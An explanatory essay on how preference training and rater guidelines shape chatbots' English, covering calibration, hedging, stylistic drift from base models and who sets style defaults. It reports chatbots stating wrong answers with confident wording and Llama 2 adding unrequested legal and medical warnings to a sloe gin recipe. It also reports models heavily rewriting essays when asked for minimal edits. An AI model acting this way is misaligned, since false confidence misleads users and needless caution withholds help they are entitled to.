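Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that the effect could run either way, since people may also perceive good answers as more confident. Their instruction to answer cautiously mixed several kinds of hedging. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. The main comparison excluded refusals, but the remaining answers could still be defensive as well as unsure, so raters may have disliked the defensiveness more than the doubt.

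Telling raters to ignore tone might not help much if they don't notice its effect. Hosking and colleagues suggest training a fixed pool of raters and combining their judgements with care, but they didn't test either remedy.

### Calibration after preference training

A speaker is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent of them happen. Words are vaguer than numbers, but a speaker who says "I'm certain" should still very rarely be wrong.

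Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt didn't ask for an indication of confidence, only about 5 per cent of answers gave one. Most of the other prompts did ask, and the chatbots then used strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", more often than weakeners. Of the answers with a strengthener, 47 per cent were wrong. Random guessing would have been wrong 75 per cent of the time, so the confident wording carried some information, but far less than it implied.

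Preference training seems to have helped make models sound more certain. Among OpenAI's models of the time, the base version and one trained on example answers both used more weakeners than strengtheners, while a version also given preference training used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. Those models are now several generations old. Moonshot has more recently warned of the same risk of overstated certainty, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

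A plain answer can also mislead. In an experiment with 25 people in the United States, Zhou and colleagues showed the beginnings of a chatbot's answers to questions about obscure capital cities. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on about 90 per cent of both the plain answers and those that began with a strengthener, but only about 10 per cent of hedged ones. People therefore treat the plain style, which the reward model scored highest, as certain, though a developer who bans both "maybe" and "I'm certain" may think of the result as neutral.

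Other groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with feedback, earning a point for relying on a correct answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When the chatbot's wording always matched its accuracy, players made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. In one variation, the chatbot gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice in 76 per cent of those rounds and in only 86 per cent of later ones, although the wording was reliable again by then. In another, it hedged five correct answers, and players made the right choice 66 per cent of the time at first but 98 per cent of the time later.

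Needless hedging did more harm at first, but false confidence did more lasting harm. The game exaggerates both effects because players had almost nothing except the wording to go on. Still, the results suggest that a developer shouldn't treat the two mistakes as equal. They are also evidence against hedging every answer to be safe, because a hedge helps people only if the answers they can trust don't have one.

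### Overconfident and over-hedged

People complain that chatbots state guesses as facts, and also that they add too many caveats to every answer. Both complaints can be true of the same model if they concern different kinds of hedge. Raters and AI judges may mark down doubt about a particular fact, which trains the model to state facts plainly. Rules about harm may also reward warnings on topics such as medicine and law, which trains it to add disclaimers there regardless of how certain the answer is. Users would then find the same model overconfident about capital cities and too cautious about vitamins.

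When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, a liqueur flavoured with berries, it warned that this "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. When told to be assertive, it called itself "helpful and knowledgeable" but still recommended seeing a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. Yet across the whole experiment, raters found Llama 2 more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. When GPT-4 judged answers for *UltraFeedback*, it gave Llama 2's chat models relatively high marks for honesty. The honesty scale counts refusals as expressions of uncertainty, so some of those marks could have come from caution about the topic.

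This shows that the two habits can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about their cause. The researchers picked the gin answers as illustrations, and Llama 2 differed from the other models in more than its preference training. A disclaimer can also sound assertive, as in Llama 2's "I would advise against attempting it", so a high rating for assertiveness doesn't have to mean certainty about facts.

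A simpler explanation is that models put ordinary hedges in the wrong places. On average, 20 per cent of the answers Zhou and colleagues collected with special prompts had strengtheners and 14 per cent had weakeners. At the accuracy rates they report, 1,000 answers would include about 94 that were confident and wrong and 45 that were hedged and right. A user who checked them all could complain of both overconfidence and unnecessary hedging, even if none of the answers contained a disclaimer.

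The 45 hedged answers are not really a fault, because a model that is right about a third of the time ought to sound unsure and will sometimes hedge a correct answer. The 94 confident errors are harder to excuse. On factual questions, this evidence supports the complaint about overconfidence much better than the one about over-hedging, which more likely comes from disclaimers and refusals. That favours the explanation based on different kinds of hedge. But Zhou and colleagues didn't sort their list of 105 weakeners by purpose, so their counts can't show whether raters dislike doubt about facts more than they dislike disclaimers.

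Researchers could test this explanation by taking answers they know to be right or wrong and adding a specific doubt to one copy of each, a polite softener to another, and a general disclaimer to a third. If the explanation is correct, raters and reward models should give lower scores to the copies with a specific doubt, even when the answer is wrong and the doubt is justified. A disclaimer should barely lower the score on a question about vitamins, and might even raise it. Researchers could also run the comparison once with Moonshot's rules and once with UltraFeedback's scale to see how much of the result comes from the written instructions.

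## How tuned models' English differs from base models and people

A chatbot's noun-heavy wording, such as "refrigeration of the rice is advisable" instead of "put the rice in the fridge", could come from its base model's training text, its tuning, or the user's request. To separate these causes, researchers give a base model and its tuned version the same text to continue, then compare both continuations with what a person wrote next. Style drift is a measurable difference between the two versions, or between a model and people.

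### Continuing the same text

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which ranged from TV scripts and podcasts to news and academic articles. They gave the first passage to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes) and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each model's continuation with the person's own second passage. They excluded any text that at least one model refused to continue or answered unusably, which left 8,290 texts with usable continuations from all six models.

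Software then counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o differed most from people on features like these:

| Feature | Made-up example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Opening the fridge, she found the rice" | 5.3 times |
| "That" as the subject of a clause | "bacteria that cause illness" | 2.6 times |
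| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "refrigeration", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "rice and beans" | 1.9 times |
| Passive with no agent | "the rice was left out" | about half |

Reinhart and colleagues call the second feature "'that' clauses as subject", which is misleading. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), which also uses Biber's list, illustrates the feature with "The graphs that are presented above", which contains an ordinary relative clause.

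The tuned versions of Llama also used the first four features much more than people did, while the base versions stayed close to human rates. The larger Llama models generally showed the same patterns as the smaller ones. A simple classifier given only the feature counts could tell a base Llama's text from a person's about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the tuned models, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

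Vocabulary followed the same pattern. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of GPT-4o's continuations, whatever the genre. The base models also overused odd words, but often because a model got stuck repeating one. One base model's overuse of "Deborah" came largely from a single text that repeated the name 308 times.

Every model was given 500 words in the right style, yet the tuned models drifted from that style even when asked to match it. This makes the results more notable than drift in an ordinary chat, which could be a default that users can change.

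GPT-4o's low rate of passives complicates the idea that tuning makes English more formal, since passives are common in academic and official prose. Usage guides and grammar checkers have long warned against passives, and GPT-4o may have learned this rule. But OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so Reinhart and colleagues could not check whether tuning was responsible.

### A scale from conversation to information

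Biber's multidimensional analysis groups features that tend to occur together and treats each group as a dimension of register, which is easier to interpret than a long list of separate feature counts. His best-known dimension runs from "involved" language, typical of conversation, to "informational" language, typical of reports. Involved texts have many contractions, second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, and verbs of thought such as "believe". Informational texts have more nouns and longer words.

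To score a text, software measures how far each feature is above or below its average in a reference collection, in standard deviations. It then adds up the involved features and subtracts the informational ones. Suppose a friend's message is 1 above average for contractions, 1.5 above for verbs of thought and 1 below for nouns, while a model's continuation is 0.5 below, average, and 1 above:

- Friend: 1 + 1.5 − (−1) = 3.5
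- Model: −0.5 + 0 − 1 = −1.5

The continuation is 5 points more informational than the message. The full dimension uses more than 20 features, so no single word or construction determines the score.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) applied Biber's six dimensions to 16 models. Each model received the first 500 words of texts from a collection of modern British English and continued them. Most models made the texts more informational and their references more explicit, as in "the kitchen counter" instead of "over there", which relies on a shared situation. Narrative style changed little.

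Human texts also change as they go on, and the second parts of the originals were 1.5 points more informational than the first. To account for this, the benchmark divides each model's average drift by the standard error of the change between the two human parts. This makes the dimensions comparable, but a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a score of 50 does not mean a model drifts 50 times as far as a person.

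The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. On average, it drifted about as much as a human text changes between its two halves. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most other models failed. Llama's tuned version sometimes did very badly, and a group of its continuations clustered at about −30, far towards the informational end.

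The benchmark also shows that training isn't the only source of drift. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo both with a short instruction to continue the text and with ChatGPT's long system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. With the long prompt, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with the short one. The request to continue the text also appeared in a different place, which may have contributed. Still, a developer's instructions can apparently change a model's register without any input from raters.

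### Triples of the same length

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news in sets of three, with one text each from a person, a base model and its tuned version. Because length affects many measures of style, they kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20 per cent of the person's.

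For each word in a continuation, Anand and colleagues found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a huge collection of public text from before 2023. The average run was longest for people, shorter for base models and shortest for tuned ones, in all five kinds of writing. Tuning moved the models away from phrases that people had already written. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that shorter runs don't make text unnatural, and a fresh metaphor would shorten them too.

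Anand and colleagues also ran the texts through programs that detect AI writing. Pangram, the most accurate, flagged 98.5 per cent of tuned continuations and 9.2 per cent of base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. The AI writing used to train such programs probably comes mainly from chatbots, so they detect the style of tuned models better than they measure how human a text is. The researchers had filtered out broken text from the base models, which may have made their output look more human than usual.

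Another problem is that the base models got plain text to continue, while the tuned models got the same text in the chat format they were built for. When the researchers gave plain text to both versions of three models, tuning still raised Pangram-style detection rates by 31 to 90 percentage points. The format explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

Tuning also made the continuations more fluent and relevant. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 50 of the sets, it preferred the tuned continuation to the base one about 94 per cent of the time for fluency and 97 per cent for relevance. Claude is a tuned model and may favour its own kind of English, but people also preferred the tuned continuations in a smaller comparison. A developer who wanted to undo the drift would have to do so without losing these gains.

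### Nouns, hedges and sentence openers

Tuned models also move towards noun-heavy, informational prose when they get a description of a situation instead of a sample to continue. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) had seven tuned models write conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports. In all five registers, every model used longer words than people did. The models also used more nominalizations and participial clauses, except for two Qwen models when writing stories. The models did especially badly at conversation, and all of their versions were less involved than real speech. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

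Studies disagree on whether models use more nouns than people. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that people used more nouns and adjectives, and fewer pronouns, than models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon families. Genre may explain part of the disagreement. Nieth and colleagues found that their models used more ordinary nouns than people in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing, which is already full of them. A model that writes everything in a similar informational style would use more nouns than people in casual registers and could use fewer in dense ones.

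Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, looked at hedges and sentence openers as well. The study compared 13 base, tuned and commercial models on 24 features, using 1,000 outputs from each. On average, 19.9 of the 24 features differed by more than 10 per cent from their rate in a sample of training text. These are some of the averages, where 100 means no difference:

| Feature | Rate as a percentage of the baseline |
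|---|---|
| Headings in Markdown (symbols that mark up plain text) | 16,853 |
| "In conclusion" | 5,048 |
| "Delve into" | 3,660 |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 332 |
| Hedges ("might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps", "maybe") | 83 |
| Formal linking words ("furthermore", "moreover") | 80 |
| Em dashes | 18 |
| Semicolons | 3 |

These numbers are weaker evidence about people's English than they seem, because all 15 prompts asked for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the baseline mixed all kinds of documents. Human essays would also contain "in conclusion" more often than the average web page. For most models the baseline was the Pile, which includes computer code, where semicolons end many lines. Semicolons were about six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, the baseline for the other models, so much of their apparent suppression comes from comparing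 prose with code.

The average for headings depends almost entirely on one small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, which used them 2,097 times as often as its baseline. Without that model, the average falls from 16,853 to about 785. Its baseline was Dolma, where headings were about 800 times rarer than in the Pile. Compared with the Pile, the model used headings only about 2.6 times as often.

Hedges fell slightly on average, although Gemini Flash used them a third more often than the baseline. Since prompts such as "discuss the potential impacts" make words like "could" more likely, a fair comparison with human essays might show a larger drop. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", than people did. All the Llama models, including the base versions, used fewer, so tuning did not create that difference.

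All 13 models started sentences with "However" more often than the baseline, but a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so most often. No sentence started with "Certainly" or "Absolutely", which people often associate with chatbots. Essay prompts rarely call for either word, so this is weak evidence about ordinary chat.

How models open and close their answers may depend more on the developer than on a style they all share. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that openings and closings distinguished the models most clearly, and word classes such as nouns and verbs much less. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more consistent with themselves on most measures that changed, but less like one another. The shared drift is therefore mainly in grammar.

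Most models write denser, noun-heavy prose with longer words, but GPT-4o uses fewer passives than people, and most of Mahapatra's models used "furthermore" and "moreover" less than the baseline. "More formal" is therefore too broad a description of their English, which resembles a modern explanatory article more than a legal letter.

### Em dashes

Many readers treat the em dash, a long dash between parts of a sentence, as a sign of AI writing. Mahapatra found the opposite, with em dashes at 18 per cent of the baseline on average. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 tuned models for 1,000-word essays and got very different rates from different models. In a second condition, the models also had to write plain paragraphs without Markdown. These are some of the rates per 1,000 words:

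| Writer | Ordinary request | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| People (eight published essays) | 3.23 | |

The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 stayed within the range of individual writers.

The two studies' different baselines can't fully explain the conflict. Mahapatra put GPT-4o Mini at 129 per cent of the Pile's rate, which works out at about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 tokens. Freeburg counted 4.16 per 1,000 words from the same model on a similar task. Tokens are shorter than words, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Differences in prompts, settings or how the programs recognised dashes may explain the rest.

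Freeburg also found that the em dash rate in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words in the base version to zero in the tuned one. The base figure comes from only four dashes in 8,186 words. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, and each dash occurred independently, all four would appear in the base version's text about 5 per cent of the time. The tuned version's zero is better supported, since Meta's tuned models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words of Freeburg's main experiment.

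Freeburg suggests that models learn from Markdown to use dashes as boundaries, and that raters then reward the dashes because they look precise and well organised. The experiments involved no raters, and in the only model family with a base model to test, tuning removed dashes. But the differences between developers suggest that tuning can make dashes more or less common. The dash rate in OpenAI's models fell by almost 90 per cent between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Freeburg reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has acknowledged adjusting the use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

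### Matching the user's grammar

A drift in chatbots' default English would matter less if they adapted to each user. People often copy the grammar of the person they are talking to without noticing, and tuned models appear to copy it even more. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) tested this with everyday conversations in which a model replaced one of the two speakers, using 1,901 replies from each of eight base models and their tuned versions.

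Software broke every turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and checked which rules each reply shared with the turn before it. Replies from all eight tuned models shared more rules with the previous turn than human replies did. The odds that a tuned model repeated a given rule were 56 per cent higher than for its base version.

But the tuned models also shared more rules with turns from unrelated conversations. Their replies used a wider variety of grammatical structures, which made matches more likely. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of different rules, the result reversed, and a tuned model's odds of repeating a rule were about 40 per cent lower than the base model's.

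Tuned models are therefore not especially good at picking up a user's grammar. The replies were small talk of at most 40 tokens, so longer conversations might give different results. Overlap in grammar rules also doesn't measure register directly, since a formal reply and a casual one can have the same basic structure. Still, a high overlap score is not evidence that a chatbot has adapted to its user.

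### Which stage causes the drift

Most of the base models above wrote more like people than their tuned versions did, but that doesn't show whether example answers, preference training or AI-written text caused the difference.

Mahapatra argues that none of this tuning is responsible, because four pairs of base and tuned models showed no statistically significant difference in average divergence. That conclusion is too strong, because four pairs with such erratic averages can't establish much either way. The average rose in three pairs, by between 138 and 1,194 per cent, and fell in the fourth, where "delve into" alone accounts for about 60 per cent of the base model's score. The Mistral pair also combined two different releases.

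Comparing copies of a model saved after each training stage shows more clearly where its habits come from. Qiu and colleagues compared such copies for two tuning procedures and found that each model's distinctive habits emerged when it learned from example answers. Preference training then strengthened some habits and weakened others. This is consistent with Zamaraeva and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3 copies, in which preference training did not make "rather than" more common overall.

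How much each training stage narrows a model's word choice can depend on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how far each stage narrowed the range of likely next words when OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training on example answers narrowed the range by 42.3 per cent and preference training by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9 and 25.6 per cent. A narrower range leaves less room for unusual registers, though it is not necessarily more formal.

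Even when a habit appears after training on example answers, the people who wrote them may not have had it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that models settled on particular metaphors after training on examples that contained none of them. The training amplified tendencies already in the base model rather than creating new ones. Story clichés may have another origin, since *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that traced recurring names, settings and jobs to preference data.

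Often other models wrote the example answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), those for OLMo 3's Instruct model came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT also judged some of its preference pairs. OLMo could therefore pick up preferences that OpenAI's raters had expressed years earlier, under guidelines that OLMo's developers had never seen. Someone comparing OLMo's training stages would attribute the change to the example answers, although it began with those raters' preferences.

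Base models' training data can also include AI-generated text. Milička and colleagues valued davinci-002 partly because it predates this problem, which they could not rule out for newer base models such as Llama. AI text in the training data might explain why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote "delve into" about 178 times as often as Mahapatra's baseline. But training on AI text doesn't always increase drift. Qwen's developers trained their models partly on such text, yet Nieth and colleagues found these models among the closest to people.

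Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, kept AI-written answers out of the new training data by using Reddit and Stack Exchange answers that people had written and voted on. They trained one copy of a model on all the answers to a question equally, and trained other copies with more weight on the answers that had more votes. The stronger the weighting, the worse the model predicted new human answers.

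To see why, suppose half of all people would answer the question about leftover rice with "bin it" and half with "best not to eat it". A model that learned from everyone equally would give each answer half the time. If voters prefer "best not to eat it", preference training might raise its share to 80 per cent. People give both answers, but the model no longer reflects how often they give each one. If voters preferred "bin it" just as strongly, the model would move equally far in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues found that reversed weights, and even random ones, made models less like people too.

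Training on preferences therefore produces some drift no matter who the raters are, but raters and their guidelines can affect its direction. Yuan and colleagues measured how well models predicted human answers and didn't count nouns or hedges, so their experiment can't show that raters caused the noun-heavy style.

Each kind of comparison leaves different explanations open:

| Comparison | Example | What could explain a difference |
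|---|---|---|
| A tuned model with people | Nieth and colleagues | The base model, any stage of tuning, or the prompt |
| A base model with its tuned version | Reinhart and colleagues | Any stage of tuning, or a difference in prompts |
| Copies of one model after each stage | Qiu and colleagues | That stage, including any AI text in its data |
| Equal and unequal weights on the same human answers | Yuan and colleagues | The weighting |

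None of these studies varied the rater guidelines. Developers are better placed to find what causes the differences in English, because they have the preference data and every intermediate version of the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that already tracks emojis, length and phrases such as "I feel like" in chosen and rejected answers, and again after each stage of training. A developer could track nominalizations or "However" in the same way, before and after changing a line in the guidelines.

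### People who write like models

Human writing may now be moving towards the models' style, most directly through editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a language model had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than those they wrote alone. When asked for only minimal edits, models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. People revising an essay typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5 per cent.

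An edit can keep a text's meaning while changing its style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had three models polish 2,000 Reddit posts and scientific papers from before ChatGPT. In 87 per cent of comparisons, the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. A writer who checks only that the meaning is unchanged might not notice a change in register.

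An analysis of more than 880,000 texts by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that language models are making writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The rise of "rather than" in research papers could be part of this trend. In scientific writing, though, grammar can be a weak sign of AI editing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to separate original texts from versions that a model had modified, and scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

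None of this proves that people's own habits have changed. Trott's *Language models and language change* distinguishes people who absorb a model's wording and use it themselves from people who merely come across more AI text. Large collections of text mix the two, because a paper full of "rather than" may contain sentences its author pasted from a chatbot. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), the researcher Morteza Dehghani says even people who don't use the models start to write like them, to sound powerful and influential. That would be a change in people's sense of good English, but it is hard to test without knowing who has used a chatbot.

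If Dehghani is right, the change will affect raters too. A rater who reads noun-heavy explanations all day may come to see them as normal and a plain answer as careless. The rater could then follow a guideline such as "write clearly" in good faith and still choose the chatbot's usual style, training the next model to use it. Standard language ideology would then favor the chatbot's style without anyone adding a rule to the guidelines.

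Familiarity could instead put raters off, as it may have done with "delve" and "nuanced" in Juzek and Ward's experiments. But raters can reject a conspicuous word more easily than a slightly higher rate of nouns, so their choices might remove clichés from tuned models' English without changing its grammar.

These changes would also make drift harder to measure. If people begin to write more like chatbots, the gap between their writing will shrink even if the models stay the same. Nieth and colleagues avoided this by using only human texts from before ChatGPT's release, but such texts will become a poorer guide to current English each year. A change in raters' taste is easier to measure. Researchers could give the same pairs of answers and the same instructions to new groups of similar raters every year and see whether their choices change.

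## Who should set the defaults

If raters' taste drifts towards the chatbots' English, a developer has to decide whether to accept the new taste or correct it. The answer depends on what a rater's judgement is for. According to Coyne, raters can stand in for the developer, supply evidence that the developer lacks, or decide on behalf of the public.

### What a rater's judgement is for

Coyne calls it "extension" when raters stand in for the developer and apply the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. If a rater picks "Nah, bin it" and the developer would have picked "It's best not to eat it", the rater has made a mistake and the developer can overrule the choice.

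When raters supply evidence, their choices give the developer a reason to change its mind. The evidence may be about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or about a community's standards, such as whether a word offends people.

When raters have authority, their choices bind the developer because of who the raters are, even if the developer thinks they chose badly. Coyne compares a group of raters with this authority to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater has no such authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions.

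Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the work | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare choices with the developer's own | Record one winner, since disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare raters with one another | Record one winner |
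| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Expect disagreement, and don't penalize it | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Expect disagreement, and don't penalize it | Use whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

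A developer that hires raters for agreeing with its staff can't consistently present their choices as the public's. OpenAI's researchers avoided this contradiction with InstructGPT by writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". But they told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose idea of helpfulness to use. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation. One rater might reject "ain't" because they assume a company would want standard English, and another because it looks like a mistake, but the two rejections would look identical in the data. A third rater might keep it because it sounds natural.

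Anthropic took a different approach to its early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which Coyne classes as evidence. Its researchers wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They didn't screen workers for agreement, but chose them mainly for the "sophistication and variation" of their conversations with the model. If sophisticated conversation meant educated standard English, the researchers also selected for taste in language. That may be one reason these raters disliked informality and jokes, although the topics they discussed could also explain it.

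### May an assistant answer in dialect?

A developer might have to decide whether to let its assistant answer the question about leftover rice with "Nah, bin it" or "Don't eat no rice what's been out all night".

Under extension, the developer writes a rule, hires people who can follow it and tests them against its own choices. This will make the assistant's style consistent, but if a rater thinks a reply in dialect is warm and clear and the developer disagrees, the rater is counted as mistaken.

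Setting the defaults by evidence involves two questions. The first is factual: linguists and speakers of the dialect can establish whether "don't eat no rice" is an error or a regular feature of the dialect. The second is whether the reply sounds friendly or mocking, which depends on how those speakers hear it. If 60 per cent of them find it friendly and 40 per cent find it mocking, recording only "friendly" would hide the main reason for caution.

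If the public had authority over the defaults, a random sample of people would vote on whether the assistant should be able to answer this way, and the developer would accept the result.

Coyne recommends extension for style, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers like. In Coyne's example, a developer chooses between an excited, informal tone and a neutral, formal one. Coyne argues that neither is the correct choice, that the model belongs to the developer, and that other people "lack standing in this matter". Elsewhere, though, Coyne says that whether "a tone is culturally appropriate" depends on a community's beliefs, and that evidence suits such questions better.

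Dialect fits both descriptions. A company can choose a cheerful or sober voice for its assistant, much as it chooses a logo, but it can't simply choose whether Pidgin speakers hear the assistant's imitation of Nigerian Pidgin as mockery.

### The developer's claim

A developer can make the rules consistent, which is harder for scattered raters or users. In *Project Omni*, the sample sentences contradicted the rules about jargon, and only someone in charge of the whole document could have corrected them. Coyne adds that extension keeps responsibility in one place, so the developer can't blame the raters if an assistant's English harms someone.

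OpenAI used this power when it wrote its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), was close to rater guidelines. OpenAI intended it as guidance for researchers and raters, and took parts of it from documents it had already used in preference training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* also mentions advice from domain experts. One objective of the draft was to "reflect well on OpenAI", partly by respecting social norms, which is a reason for a model to sound like a good customer assistant.

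In 2025 OpenAI put its Model Spec in the public domain, as announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. According to OpenAI, that version had one section on a warm, empathetic conversational style and another on formatting and delivery. By October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) listed "choosing sensible defaults" among its general principles, and users and developers could override many of the defaults.

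OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how firmly each kind of rule applies. Users can't override hard rules, such as those against helping to make a bomb. They can override defaults about truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction. Tone and style are weaker defaults that context alone can change. Someone who types "lol is this rice ok" could therefore get a casual reply without asking for one. OpenAI lists tone, depth, format and point of view among the things users can steer, and doesn't mention dialect.

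The same article says the Spec's examples should also demonstrate the desired tone and style, "which can be difficult to convey in prose". A sample answer in the Spec, like one in rater guidelines, can therefore set a norm of English that no rule states.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. But care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", so a general standard of register remains, and the model has to infer what that standard requires.

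In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that, along with style guidance, OpenAI deleted passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which Mowshowitz considers values. Before a developer can leave style to users, it has to decide what counts as style, and that decision is open to dispute.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company collects outside opinions through feedback forms, published criticism and what it calls efforts to gather democratic inputs, and it credits this feedback with many changes. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the October version. In Coyne's terms, this feedback is evidence, since OpenAI can ignore it. It is also weak evidence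 about the public, because people who answer a technology company's call for comments are unlikely to be typical users.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue. Good character doesn't determine register, though, since a kind and honest person could say either "bin it" or "it's best not to eat it". A developer that relies on character leaves the choice of register to the model's other training, including whatever its raters and AI judges preferred.

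Deleting a style rule has a similar effect, because the assistant still has to answer in some style. On the day OpenAI retired its guidance, it also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who were on the Free and Go plans or weren't signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, so the default English a person received depended partly on what they paid.

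OpenAI had made similar changes earlier in the year. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality "more conversational" in January and GPT-5.5 Instant "more natural in everyday conversations" in May. Many users probably welcomed these changes, but someone at OpenAI had to decide what sounds natural, and the notes don't explain how. "Style should adapt to what people prefer" also leaves open which people OpenAI asks and how it measures their preferences. Critics could at least dispute the wording of a detailed rule.

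The main objection to the developer's claim is that a private company gains power over a public language. Coyne answers that the company owns the model and has a reputation to protect. This argument works well when an assistant speaks as itself, since a newspaper may also choose its house style. It works less well when the assistant drafts a user's job application or edits a message to a friend, because the user is then speaking. Models asked for only minimal edits have cut many of the pronouns from people's essays, and a company's reputation is a poor reason for doing that.

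Users who dislike one chatbot's English can try another company's, but that may not help someone who wants fewer nouns, because competing models share much of their grammar.

### Raters and users

Raters see how guidelines apply to actual sentences. A guideline writer may think "avoid awkward phrasing" is harmless, while a rater sees that it penalizes "cold make the starch harden" in a clear answer. Raters could report such cases and propose exceptions.

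Nobody chose the raters to speak for other users, so they have no mandate to set the defaults. Their freedom is also limited. OpenAI tested InstructGPT's raters against its researchers' choices, and NVIDIA discarded outlying scores from its dataset. A developer that constrains its raters like this can't then defend its chatbot's style by pointing out that raters prefer it. Coyne calls such a defence misattribution and compares it to what three other philosophers have named "agency laundering". The defence makes the company appear to share responsibility with people who had little power to disagree.

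Even answering raters' questions can reduce their independence. OpenAI's researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's researchers used a Slack channel. This is sensible if raters are meant to reproduce the developer's judgement, but if the developer wants the raters' own sense of good English, every answer from staff makes their choices less informative.

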